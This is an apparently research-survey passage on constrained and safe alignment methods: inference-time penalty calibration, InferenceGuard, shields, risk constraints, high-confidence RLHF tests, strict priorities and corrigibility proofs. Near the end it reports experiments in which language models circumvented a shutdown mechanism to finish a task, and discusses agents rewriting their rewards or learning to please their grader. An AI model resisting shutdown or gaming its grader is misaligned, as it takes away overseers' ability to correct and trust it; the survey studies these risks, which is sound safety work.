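Suppose a frozen model gives two answers equally often. Answer A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, and β = 1. The best policy then gives answer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ − 1)), which is 73% without a penalty. An expected cost of 0.25 requires exp(λ − 1) = 3, so λ = 1 + ln 3, or about 2.1. A binary search between 0 and 4 first tries λ = 2, where the expected cost is 0.27, slightly too high, and then λ = 3, where it is 0.12. Ten steps narrow λ to an interval of width 0.004. A budget of 0.01 would need λ = 5.6, and no finite λ meets a budget of zero, because the formula never gives answer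 A a probability of zero.

### Calibrating λ on sampled answers

Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model because it has too many possible answers. Chittepu and colleagues instead sampled 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and used averages over these samples. As a precaution, they resampled the calibration data 10,000 times and took a λ near the top of the resulting range. The resampling took about two minutes.

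Once λ is known, the simplest way to use it is best-of-N. The frozen model writes 20 answers, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. λ is exact only for sampling from π_λ, not for picking the top score, although Chittepu and colleagues treat it as exact for best-of-N. In the two-answer example with λ = 2.1, best-of-20 returns answer A only if all 20 samples are A, which happens about once in a million runs, while the budget would allow A a quarter of the time. With λ just below 1, the method almost always returns A. The returned answer switches at different values of λ for different prompts, so the average over many prompts still changes gradually.

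The table shows what happened when they varied the budget for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

| Budget d | Calibrated λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5 | No solution | – |

The cost stayed within every feasible budget, but λ rose tenfold between the budgets of −4.25 and −4.5 because the samples contained few answers with a lower cost. More samples per prompt would probably make a budget of −5 feasible.

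The budgets are hard to interpret because the cost model learned only from comparisons, which leaves its zero point arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues chose a budget of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, another 3-billion-parameter model, to suit each model's starting costs. An outsider can't tell from either number how many harmful answers the budget allows.

They also prove a bound on the error in λ from using a limited sample. Part of it depends on the number of answers per prompt, K:

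(C/√K)·(q + q²/2), where q = exp(2(R + ΛC)/β)

R and C are the largest possible sizes of reward and cost, and Λ is the top of the search range. This expression is meant to bound the error in the estimated average cost. With modest values of R = C = 1, Λ = 2 and β = 1, and with K = 20, it comes to about 18,300, although costs between −1 and 1 can't produce an error above 2. Under these assumptions the theorem applies only if the total error is below 1, which would take more than 6 billion answers per prompt. The part of the bound that depends on the number of prompts is much smaller, about 0.21 for 2,000 prompts and 95% confidence. The real error is probably small, but the theorem doesn't prove this, so the resampling is a better guide.

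### Tests against trained models

Chittepu and colleagues compared best-of-20 with trained models on 1,024 test prompts, using larger reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project as judges. The calibrated λ was 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. For Llama, λ = 0 led to very harmful answers, while λ = 2 made answers less helpful and only slightly safer than λ = 0.6. The calibrated version balanced helpfulness and safety better than any other run-time method, but a model trained with Safe RLHF did better.

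In theory, Safe RLHF training aims at the same policy π_λ, so this difference comes from how closely each method approaches it. Training can make rare answers common, but best-of-N can only choose from answers the frozen model samples. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears among 20 samples only 2% of the time.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, Safe RLHF again came out ahead, but raising λ from 0 to 0.6 or 2 hardly affected the ratings of best-of-20. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges. This may be part of the explanation, but the same GPT judge rated answers as less harmful when λ rose in a different run-time method, so it could detect such a change. It seems at least as likely that λ changed the cost scores more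 than it changed anything a reader would notice.

The other method, CD-Q, applies the penalised score to each word as the model writes. The exact probability of the next word under π_λ depends on every possible way of finishing the answer, which nobody can compute, so the calibrated λ is only a rule of thumb here. CD-Q trains a network to predict the finished answer's score. Two simpler methods score unfinished text more directly, but they produced less helpful answers than the model ordinarily does.

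### A separate budget for each answer

A calibrated λ limits only the average cost. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead gives every answer its own budget. As the model writes, the system subtracts the cost of the new text from that budget. An answer keeps its ordinary score while budget remains and gets an infinite penalty once the budget runs out.

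They prove that if the best policy under this score has a finite expected penalty, its answers exceed the budget with probability zero. Each answer over the budget has an infinite penalty, so any positive probability of such answers would make the expected penalty infinite.

The guarantee assumes that costs are never negative, since otherwise an answer could exceed the budget and later come back under it. It also assumes that some policy can stay within the budget for every prompt, and that the system finds the best policy. "Safe" means only that the cost model's scores stay within the budget.

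Their working system, InferenceGuard, only partly satisfies these assumptions. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large number and searches for a good answer in blocks of 32 tokens, sampling 128 continuations and keeping the best quarter. A small network predicts whether the answer will stay within the budget. The average costs that Ji and colleagues report are mostly negative, which breaks the first assumption unless the system sets negative costs to zero.

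The table shows results for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training.

| Method | Answers within budget | Average reward | Average cost | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.33 | 1.1 |
| Best of 500, linear penalty with λ = 5 | 52.2% | 6.04 | −1.27 | 145 |
| Best of 500, budget for each answer | 65.7% | 7.78 | 0.42 | 145 |
| InferenceGuard with the small network | 91.0% | 6.81 | −1.01 | 71 |

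The linear penalty produced a lower average cost than the separate budgets, but more answers exceeded the limit. The linear penalty favors safer answers even among those already within the limit, which doesn't help with prompts where the model struggles to stay within it. With separate budgets, the system returns a compliant answer whenever it has one, so apparently none of the 500 candidates was within budget for about a third of the prompts.

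InferenceGuard raised the share of answers within budget from 75.9% to 100% on a model already trained with Safe RLHF. But the same cost model both guided the search and determined which answers counted as safe. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreak prompts to future work.

One of the paper's baselines shows that the inaction trap also exists at run time. It chose words using only the cost model's score, not reward. With the safety-trained model, 98.4% of its answers stayed within budget, but the answers' average reward was 0.01, compared with 5.83 for the model alone, and the published samples are barely grammatical.

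### Run-time and training-time methods in cyber defence

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) compares a run-time method with a change to the training reward. The agents defend a simulated computer network against an attacker by monitoring machines, removing malware and restoring compromised hosts. The ordinary reward ignores the network's critical servers, which handle logins, the database and the website, so an agent trained on it leaves them unprotected.

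The training-time method adds a bonus of λ whenever the agent's action helps to protect these servers. The run-time method keeps the original policy and mixes it with one that favours protective actions:

π = (1 − α)·π_original + α·π_protective

A third version switches completely to the protective policy when it detects that an attacker has hit a critical server, and switches back afterwards. It reacts one step late because the damage must be detected first.

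The table gives results, averaged over five training runs, for agents meant to protect all the critical servers. Resilience loss measures damage to these servers, and lower is better. The reward covers the rest of the network and is never above zero.

| Method | Loss, 16 hosts | Loss, 31 hosts | Loss, 46 hosts | Loss, 61 hosts | Reward, 16 hosts | Reward, 61 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 | −588 | −2,358 |
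| Training bonus, λ = 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 | −1,146 | −2,938 |
| Run-time mixture, α = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −1,947 | −17,833 |
| Protective policy only, α = 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −5,492 | −47,764 |
| Run-time switching | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −1,842 | −17,074 |

On the two smaller networks, the training bonus was clearly better, with less damage and a higher reward. On the largest, it had no effect. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that, with so many possible actions, the agent received the bonus too rarely to learn from it. The run-time methods kept working because they don't require the agent to learn the new priority.

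However, the run-time methods greatly reduced the total reward. On the largest network, they earned less than the −9,248 earned by an agent that only monitors and never defends anything, so they protected the critical servers but did worse on the rest of the network than no defence. The paper's preferred measure, the share of steps in which the agent takes a protective action, does not reflect this loss. It was about 0.5 for the mixture on every network, which is almost guaranteed because half of the mixture's choices come from the protective policy.

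Run-time switching has a clear advantage when the attacker ignores the critical servers. In the 16-host network, switching did not lower the reward in this case, earning −724 compared with −729 for the original policy. The agent trained with the bonus earned −955 because it kept guarding servers that were not under attack.

The study is only indirect evidence about penalties, because its training term is a bonus and its mixture is weaker than the exponential formula. If the original policy takes a dangerous action 20% of the time, a mixture with α = 0.5 still takes it at least 10% of the time, however high the action's cost. Under the exponential formula, π_λ, a high enough cost makes that probability arbitrarily small.

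### Removing actions instead of scoring them

A hard filter blocks actions that could break a rule, however much reward they would earn. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build such a filter, called a shield, from a formal rule and a simplified model of the environment. Before the agent starts, an algorithm treats the task as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks any action that might take the agent out of this set.

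In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to two litres flow in per second, and once the valve opens it has to stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A cost model that penalised only an overflow would assign no penalty at 94 litres, when it may already be too late to prevent one.

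A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement works even with a frozen policy. During training, the designers can also penalise the agent for each forbidden choice. But Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee the trained policy will avoid such choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

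The guarantee holds only if the simplified model covers everything the environment can do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer shield that doesn't need such a model. The shield multiplies each action's probability by the estimated probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the formula for π_λ with exp(−λc/β) equal to the estimated probability of safety, so a soft shield is a run-time penalty. The cost is infinite only for an action whose estimated probability of safety is 0.

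Ascari and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated car that chooses which junction to drive to next. A network estimates whether the whole stretch of road will be safe, so the shield accounts for more than the next step. On the smaller of two maps, where the car sometimes repeats its last move by accident, the shield cut violations during training by 79% compared with a fixed penalty. A version with a network trained beforehand cut them by 99%. Both reductions were almost the same when measured against a Lagrange multiplier instead.

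On the larger map, the safe route during school hours is a long detour. The researchers tried six penalties between 0.1 and 1, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and none of the penalised agents learned to reach it. Reaching the goal safely was still the best policy under every penalty, so the failure came from training. The shielded agents did learn the route, but the tests assume correct rules and perfect sensors, which favours the shield.

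*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for penalties on an easier task, in which an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava and loses 1 point for falling in. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, while shielded agents rarely did.

### Computing cost and mistakes by the scorer

Training with a penalty takes a large amount of computation once, while run-time scoring adds computation to every answer. Best-of-20 needs 20 answers and 40 scores for each reply. InferenceGuard took about 70 seconds longer per answer than Alpaca-7B alone, which adds up to more than two years for a million answers generated one after another. Shields can add much less time. With a network trained beforehand, Ascari and colleagues' soft shield took 104 seconds per 100,000 steps on the larger map, compared with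 95 for the fixed penalty. A hard shield needs most of its computation in advance, but the amount grows with the complexity of the rule and of the simplified environment.

Run-time selection can also magnify a scorer's mistakes. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers to some prompt are harmful, but the cost model rates them as safe and the reward model rates them above all others. Without selection, a user sees such an answer 2% of the time. With best-of-20, there is a 33% chance that at least one is among the candidates and is therefore selected. With best-of-500, it is almost certain. Training with a penalty can exploit the same mistake, but at run time the designers can replace the cost model and see the benefit immediately.

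### When every candidate is bad

If each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being safe, all 20 candidates are unsafe 82% of the time, and best-of-N still returns the one with the highest penalised score. The formula for π_λ has the same weakness, because a cost that every answer shares cancels out of the probabilities. If a soft shield has only two actions to choose from and estimates that they are 1% and 2% likely to be safe, it still takes one of them. InferenceGuard tries again with different words, but after the last attempt it continues with whatever it has.

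Alshiekh and colleagues' hard shield handles this case differently. The agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and if the shield forbids all of them, it picks a permitted action that isn't on the list. They prove that a permitted action always exists, as long as the environment behaves as their simplified model allows.

A chatbot could get similar protection by returning a fixed refusal whenever no candidate is within budget, and a phone agent could hand the call to a person. A moving car may have no equivalent fallback, since stopping can be as dangerous as continuing. A shield for a car therefore has to intervene while a safe action still exists.

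## From compliance on average to compliance in every case

A hard shield checks every action, but most of the penalties described so far limit only an average, so the violations can be concentrated in one kind of case. If 5% of callers claim to be in a hurry, a phone agent with a budget of 0.05 can skip the identity check for all of them, as long as it checks everyone else. A fraudster can then avoid the check by claiming to be in a hurry.

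### What a limit on the average allows

A tighter budget helps less than it seems to when a system has many users. A budget of 0.001 violations per conversation still allows about 10,000 violations in ten million conversations.

In Safe RLHF, harmless answers have negative costs, so they can also offset harmful ones. For example, if a model gives ninety harmless answers with a cost of −1 each and ten harmful ones with a cost of 5 each, the average cost is −0.4, which meets a budget of zero.

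Stronger requirements apply to the whole distribution of C, the cost of a single answer or of a single run of a longer task. The table shows how they apply to these hundred answers, with d = 0 and α = 0.05.

| Requirement | Condition | Result for the hundred answers |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the average | The average of C is at most d | Met, at −0.4 |
| Chance constraint | C exceeds d with probability at most α | Broken, at 10% |
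| Conditional value at risk | The costliest share α of cases has an average of at most d | Broken, at 5 |
| Stochastic dominance | For every level c, C exceeds c no more often than under a reference model | Depends on the reference model |
| No violation in any run | C never exceeds d | Broken |

A chance constraint counts harmful answers without measuring how harmful they are. If the ten harmful answers each had a cost of 5,000, the share over budget would still be 10%. A limit on conditional value at risk accounts for severity and implies both requirements above. If the average cost of the worst 5% of answers is at most d, then no more than 5% of answers can exceed d, and the overall average can't exceed d.

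Stochastic dominance can rule out a model that improves on the reference model on average. Suppose the reference model gives eighty answers with a cost of 0 and twenty with a cost of 3. The new model has a lower average cost and half as many harmful answers, but it does not dominate the reference model, because 10% of its answers have a cost above 4 and none of the reference model's do. Dominance also only compares the two models, so a model that dominates a very harmful reference can still be harmful.

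### Penalties on single runs

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) shows that different penalties can reproduce several of these requirements. The rectified penalties in earlier sections apply to the average cost. Jiang and colleagues instead penalise each run separately and then average the penalties. For the hundred answers above, a rectified penalty on the average cost is zero, while the average of max(0, C) is 0.5.

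In a long task, the agent can respond to such a penalty sensibly only if it knows how much cost it has already run up. An electric car, for example, should choose its route according to how much charge is left as well as where it is. Jiang and colleagues therefore add the running total of costs to the state that the agent observes. The size of the penalty for a run over budget then determines the requirement:

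- With a fixed penalty λ for each run over budget, the expected penalty is λ times the probability of exceeding the budget. The best policy is then also the best one under some chance constraint.
- With a penalty of λ for each unit over budget, the best policy is also the best one under some limit on the average excess.
- With an infinite penalty, the best policy never exceeds the budget, provided that some policy can achieve this.

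Jiang and colleagues call the limit on average excess a form of conditional value at risk. It isn't the standard definition, but the two are closely related, because the average of the costliest share α of runs is at most

d + (average excess)/α

With an average excess of 0.5 and α = 0.1, this gives 5, which is exactly the average of the ten harmful answers.

In all these results, the designer chooses λ and discovers the resulting α afterwards. A bound similar to the earlier one for rectified penalties can instead guide the choice of λ in advance. Suppose some policy never exceeds the budget, and ignoring the budget would raise the expected reward by at most G compared with the best such policy. Under a fixed penalty λ for each run over budget, the best policy then exceeds the budget with probability at most G/λ. With G = 10, λ = 10,000 keeps this probability at or below 0.001.

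The experiments test only part of the theory. In one grid world, 5% of moves went in a random direction, and the agent had to reach a goal without passing through more than about one pit. Two versions of the method kept the average cost within the limit after about 1,000 training episodes, while a competing method earned more reward but exceeded twice the permitted cost. These results concern only averages. Jiang and colleagues did not test chance constraints because they knew of no suitable method to compare with. For the limit on excess cost, their method did slightly better than an existing one on a task of merging a car into traffic. The starting value of λ and its lower bound may need tuning for each task.

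### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Some of the researchers behind the run-time calibration of λ have also worked on the tails of the cost distribution. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, train a language model by comparing its costs with those of a reference model rank by rank. The cheapest answers of one model are set against the cheapest answers of the other, and so on up to the costliest. The constraint is

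average over ranks of w·max(0, reference cost − new cost) ≥ κ

where the weights w determine how much each rank counts. Putting all the weight on the highest ranks focuses training on conditional value at risk, and equal weights treat all ranks alike.

This constraint does not ensure dominance, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. It adds up the improvements at ranks where the new model is better and ignores the ranks where it is worse. Suppose the reference model's answers all have a cost of 0, and the new model's answers have a cost of −12 in 90% of cases and 200 in the rest. With equal weights, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the constraint with κ = 10, the value used in the experiments. But the new model's average cost is 9.2, so it is worse than the reference on average and far worse in the costliest 10% of cases.

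With equal weights, the constraint is weaker than an ordinary limit on the average. Any model whose average cost is at least 10 below the reference satisfies it, but the example shows that a model can also satisfy it without meeting that limit. The guarantees in the paper therefore also require that the new model is not worse at any rank that counts. Chittepu and colleagues write that training typically comes close to meeting this condition, but the constraint doesn't enforce it.

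They trained a model with 3 billion parameters, using seven sets of weights and three training runs for each. The table compares four of the seven sets with Safe RLHF. The second column shows how many answers the cost model scored as safe. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o-mini judged the new model's answer less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The remaining comparisons were ties.

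| Weights | Scored as safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (limit on the average) | 93% | – | – |
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Concentrated around one rank | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Only the costliest answers | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising exponentially with rank | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The paper describes its models as consistently safer than Safe RLHF, but two of the seven had a lower share of safe answers. Emphasising high-cost answers seems to help a little. The model trained only on its highest-cost answers had lower costs than Safe RLHF among such answers but a higher average cost, so reducing the highest costs can conflict with reducing the average. It was also less helpful according to the reward model. On HarmBench, its lead of 4 percentage points is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the exponential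 version's lead is more convincing.

### Guarantees from a limited sample

All these requirements concern the true distribution of costs, which designers can only estimate from a sample. A model may stay within its budget on that sample and exceed it on new data.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, address this with what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerance δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

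Pr(g(solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the random sample of data that the algorithm receives. With δ = 0.1, the algorithm may return an unacceptable solution for at most one sample in ten, which is different from allowing one answer in ten to be harmful.

A typical Seldonian algorithm trains a candidate on one part of its data and tests it on the rest. If the test doesn't show with enough confidence that the candidate is acceptable, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the user can keep the existing system.

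Thomas and colleagues argue that a penalty in the objective can't replace this test, because an algorithm with limited data may return a solution far from the best one. They used a standard algorithm and a Seldonian one to try to improve the rule for how much insulin a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes injects before meals. The standard algorithm's objective penalised dangerously low blood sugar, but the algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data.

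Another experiment used entrance exams to predict the grades of 43,303 university students. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence. The user only had to state the acceptable difference, without working out which penalty would produce it.

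*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained. A company that buys a finished model could still run the held-out test on it, but if the model failed, the company would not learn from the test how to make it compliant.

### High-confidence training for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the same approach to Safe RLHF. The method, HC-RLHF, first trains a model against a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the cost to its average. It then generates answers to prompts set aside for the test, scores them with the cost model, and calculates

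average cost + t·s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of answers, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ. The model passes if this upper bound is within the budget. With 4,000 answers, a standard deviation of 10 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.2 above the measured average, so a model has to beat its budget by at least that much.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a budget of zero and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the budget. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. The trials show that pessimistic training works, but they reveal little about whether the test catches bad models, because every candidate passed it.

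A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and five budgets, from 0 down to −12, with only one trial for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times. HC-RLHF also won on helpfulness, 55 to 30.

The guarantee still covers only the average of the cost model's scores. It adds confidence that the model meets its budget but doesn't make the budget stricter. The test also can't detect any kind of harm that the cost model misses.

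Rare catastrophes also make the statistical test unreliable. Suppose a model's answers usually have a cost of −1, but one in 10,000 has a cost of 50,000. The true average is about 4, well over a budget of zero. A test of 4,000 answers has a 67% chance of including no catastrophic answer, in which case the sample average is exactly −1 and the model passes. The error rate is therefore 67% instead of the intended 10%. The t-test assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, and 4,000 answers are far too few for that here.

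Hoeffding's inequality, the paper's alternative, needs no such assumption but requires a known range of possible costs. In this example, the safety margin would be about 850 with 4,000 answers, so no model could pass. Reducing the margin to 1 would take almost 3 billion answers.

Counting violations is easier, but it also requires a lot of data when the acceptable rate is low. Showing with 90% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of a model's answers is a violation takes about 2,300 answers in a row without a violation. For a rate of one in ten million, it takes about 23 million.

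### When users or prompts change

HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that the prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose that 1% of test prompts are jailbreak attempts, and that the model violates the requirement on 5% of those and on no other prompts. The violation rate is 0.0005, which meets a budget of 0.001. If jailbreak attempts rise to 20% of prompts after release, the rate becomes 0.01, ten times the budget, although the model hasn't changed.

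Users are likely to cause such a shift. People who find a prompt that works can share it, and the paper mentions that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. The statistical test does not protect against this, however many prompts it includes, because its results apply only to the mix of prompts that the designers sampled.

Repeated testing can also weaken the guarantee. If the designers respond to "No Solution Found" by training a new candidate and testing again, each attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. If ten unsafe candidates each have a 10% chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. Designers who plan to make several attempts therefore need a stricter δ for each.

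### An infinite penalty

Statistical tests can't show that a violation will never happen, which is one reason to consider an infinite penalty for violations. The theorem by Jiang and colleagues on infinite penalties seems to support this, but their proof assumes that some policy never exceeds the budget.

Their own grid world probably breaks that assumption. Since any move may go in a random direction, a long enough run of bad luck can carry the agent through several pits, whatever it tries to do. Every policy therefore has at least a small probability of an infinite penalty, which makes its expected score minus infinity. An agent that keeps well away from the pits gets the same expected score as one that heads straight for them.

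A very large finite penalty avoids this but creates another problem. Suppose the penalty for a violation is a billion and two actions differ in expected reward by 10. The choice then depends on whether their estimated risks differ by more than

10 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.00000001

or one in a hundred million. Nobody can estimate the risks of a phone call or a car journey that precisely, so errors in the risk estimates would usually decide what the system does. Someone who wants a system to ignore reward whenever safety is at stake may accept that reward has little influence here. But the choice doesn't reliably favour safety either, because the noise is as likely to favour the riskier action.

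Very large penalties also cause rounding problems. Numbers in the common 32-bit floating-point format are 64 apart near a billion, so adding a reward of 10 to a penalty of a billion leaves the total unchanged. If a training algorithm stores scores in this format, successful and unsuccessful calls get the same score after a violation.

### Strict priorities

A strict priority ordering, which mathematicians call lexicographic, avoids infinite numbers. The system compares its options on the most important objective first and uses the next objective only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. If every option carries some risk, the system can still pick the least risky one.

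*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses such a rule for an agent that has to follow norms. The agent picks the action with the fewest expected violations. If several actions tie, it picks the one that relies least on making norms inapplicable to itself, and if some still tie, the one with the highest reward. *LPPG-RL* (2025) builds strict priorities into training. It looks for policy updates that respect the more important objectives before considering the less important ones, so no one has to choose weights.

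For language models, *SPA* (2025) puts harmlessness strictly above helpfulness, and states that this formulation guarantees harmlessness is never sacrificed for helpfulness. But it approximates the ordering by fine-tuning a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and fine-tuning on examples can't guarantee how the model will rank every new pair.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that an AI needs strict priorities to accept being switched off. If the penalty for ignoring a shutdown instruction is finite, a valuable enough task outweighs it. The paper mentions experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Its solution is to make obeying the instruction infinitely more important than any task. Such a scale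 is called non-Archimedean because no number of gains from tasks can add up to the value of obeying.

The main objection to strict priorities is that exact ties are rare when outcomes are uncertain. A car whose first priority is to cause no deaths would choose its route by the risk of death alone. If one route were safer by one in a trillion, the car would take it even if it were ten hours longer, and if staying parked were safest, the car would never leave. In this respect a strict ordering is worse than a penalty of a billion, because even the smallest difference in risk overrides every lower priority.

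Designers can treat risks as tied when they differ by less than some tolerance, or when both are below an acceptable level. This makes the system useful again, but the system may then take as much risk as the tolerance allows. It is better to reserve the highest priorities for acts that the system can check before it takes them. For example, an agent can never be certain whether a caller will turn out to be a fraudster, but it can know whether it has completed the identity check. Many actions can then tie at exactly zero violations, and reward can decide between them.

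### Priorities with finite weights

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds on this kind of local check. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down, and does not try to influence whether they do. In the simplest version of the model, the agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either approve the action or switch the agent off. The agent's objective is a weighted sum of five terms. The weights in the table are invented, but they satisfy the theorem's conditions when the smallest possible impact penalty is 1.

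| Priority | What the term scores | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting for approval | −1 or 1 | 8 |
| 2 | Keeping the off-switch available | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Making only true statements | −1 or 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Avoiding irreversible effects, with a version of attainable utility preservation | −1 to 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Usefulness for the task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

If the agent acts without approval, its score is at most −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. If it waits, its score is at least 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. Waiting is therefore always better, and by similar comparisons the best policy tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. The priorities are strictly ordered in effect, even though the weights are small. A finite penalty is sufficient here because usefulness has a limit and each violation lowers the score by at least a fixed amount.

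Benavoli and colleagues' infinite scale is therefore necessary only if tasks can be arbitrarily valuable or violations arbitrarily small. The second is a concern for the fourth term, the impact penalty. Almost anything a useful agent does changes the future a little, so a realistic measure of impact may have no smallest nonzero value. If the smallest impact penalty is 0.001 instead of 1, the term's weight has to exceed 2,000, and the weights above it have to be larger still.

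Nayebi presents the five separate terms as a way around a theorem that no single reward can produce corrigible behaviour in every environment of a certain kind. These environments give positive rewards for catastrophes and let the agent replace all its future rewards with a number more than twice as large as any it could otherwise earn. But once the weights are fixed, the five terms also add up to a single reward, and by the same proof an agent that maximised this sum would rewrite its rewards if it could. The positive result holds because the agent in that model can't rewrite its rewards. Separate terms are useful because people can inspect and test each one, but they don't avoid the theorem.

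### How far the proof extends

The guarantee becomes much weaker when the agent acts over many steps. A violation now might increase later rewards, so the proof requires each safety margin to exceed the largest possible change in later rewards. Nayebi concludes that, in the best case, suitable weights exist if the discount factor γ is below 1/3, and suggests capping rewards when γ is larger.

The limit seems to be stricter than that. The margin for the fourth term is smaller than its own weight, α₄. The possible change in later rewards is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, and the conditions make the first three weights large enough that this sum is more than 4.5·α₄. The margin can exceed the possible change only if γ is below 1/10. Even at γ = 1/10, a reward three steps ahead counts for a thousandth of an immediate one, which is of little use for planning a phone call.

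Learned terms contain errors, and Nayebi bounds the resulting probability of failure. For a single step with the weights in the table, an error of at most 0.01 in the total score allows failures in up to about 7% of cases, even if the agent plans perfectly. The bound grows very quickly with the number of steps, because discounting means that late violations barely lower the total score. With γ = 0.1 and ten steps, the bound includes a factor of about 1.1 billion.

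The paper's summary refers to the mean-squared error of each term, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error in any situation, which is much stronger. A model of truthfulness can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a few statements, and an optimiser may find exactly those. The paper has no experiments measuring how large such errors are.

Nayebi also proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether a violation will ever occur, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This result doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems, such as a shield with a simplified model of its environment.

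Even a perfectly corrigible agent can do harm if the person in charge doesn't pay attention. In one of the paper's examples, the agent always waits for approval and tells the truth, but the person approves everything and ends up worse off each time. The guarantee that people benefit therefore assumes they switch the agent off whenever its proposed action would do more harm than stopping. A bank could have an employee approve each step of every call, but the employee would then do much of the work the phone agent was supposed to take over.

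## What a trained model keeps of the penalty

Nayebi's guarantees, like most of the theorems in earlier sections, concern the best policy for a stated objective, but the trained model may behave quite differently. The penalty λ is not subtracted when the phone agent skips an identity check on a live call, so whether it skips the check depends on how the penalty changed its weights during training.

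### How a penalty changes the weights

In policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, each sampled action changes the weights roughly in proportion to

A · ∇ log π(action | situation)

Here ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes the sampled action more probable. The advantage, A, measures how far the attempt's reward, after any penalty, is above or below the group's average. The penalty affects the update only by changing A, so it can make the update larger or smaller, or reverse it.

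The size of the penalty can matter less than it does in theory. A common training method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. In the earlier example of ten calls, half of which skip the check, every reward is λ/2 above or below the average. The standard deviation is also λ/2, so the advantages are 1 and −1 whether λ is 0.5 or 50.

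Each update also changes behaviour in situations that training never included, because the same weights produce every answer. The objective doesn't determine what that behaviour will be. The phone agent might learn to verify every caller, or only callers who resemble those in training, or to do whatever seems likely to score well with its grader. If these habits lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same reward, so more training with the same penalty gives no reason to prefer one of them.

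### Which words the penalty trains

Even within a single answer, the penalty affects some words much more than others. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that minimises

λ·J_C(π) + D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

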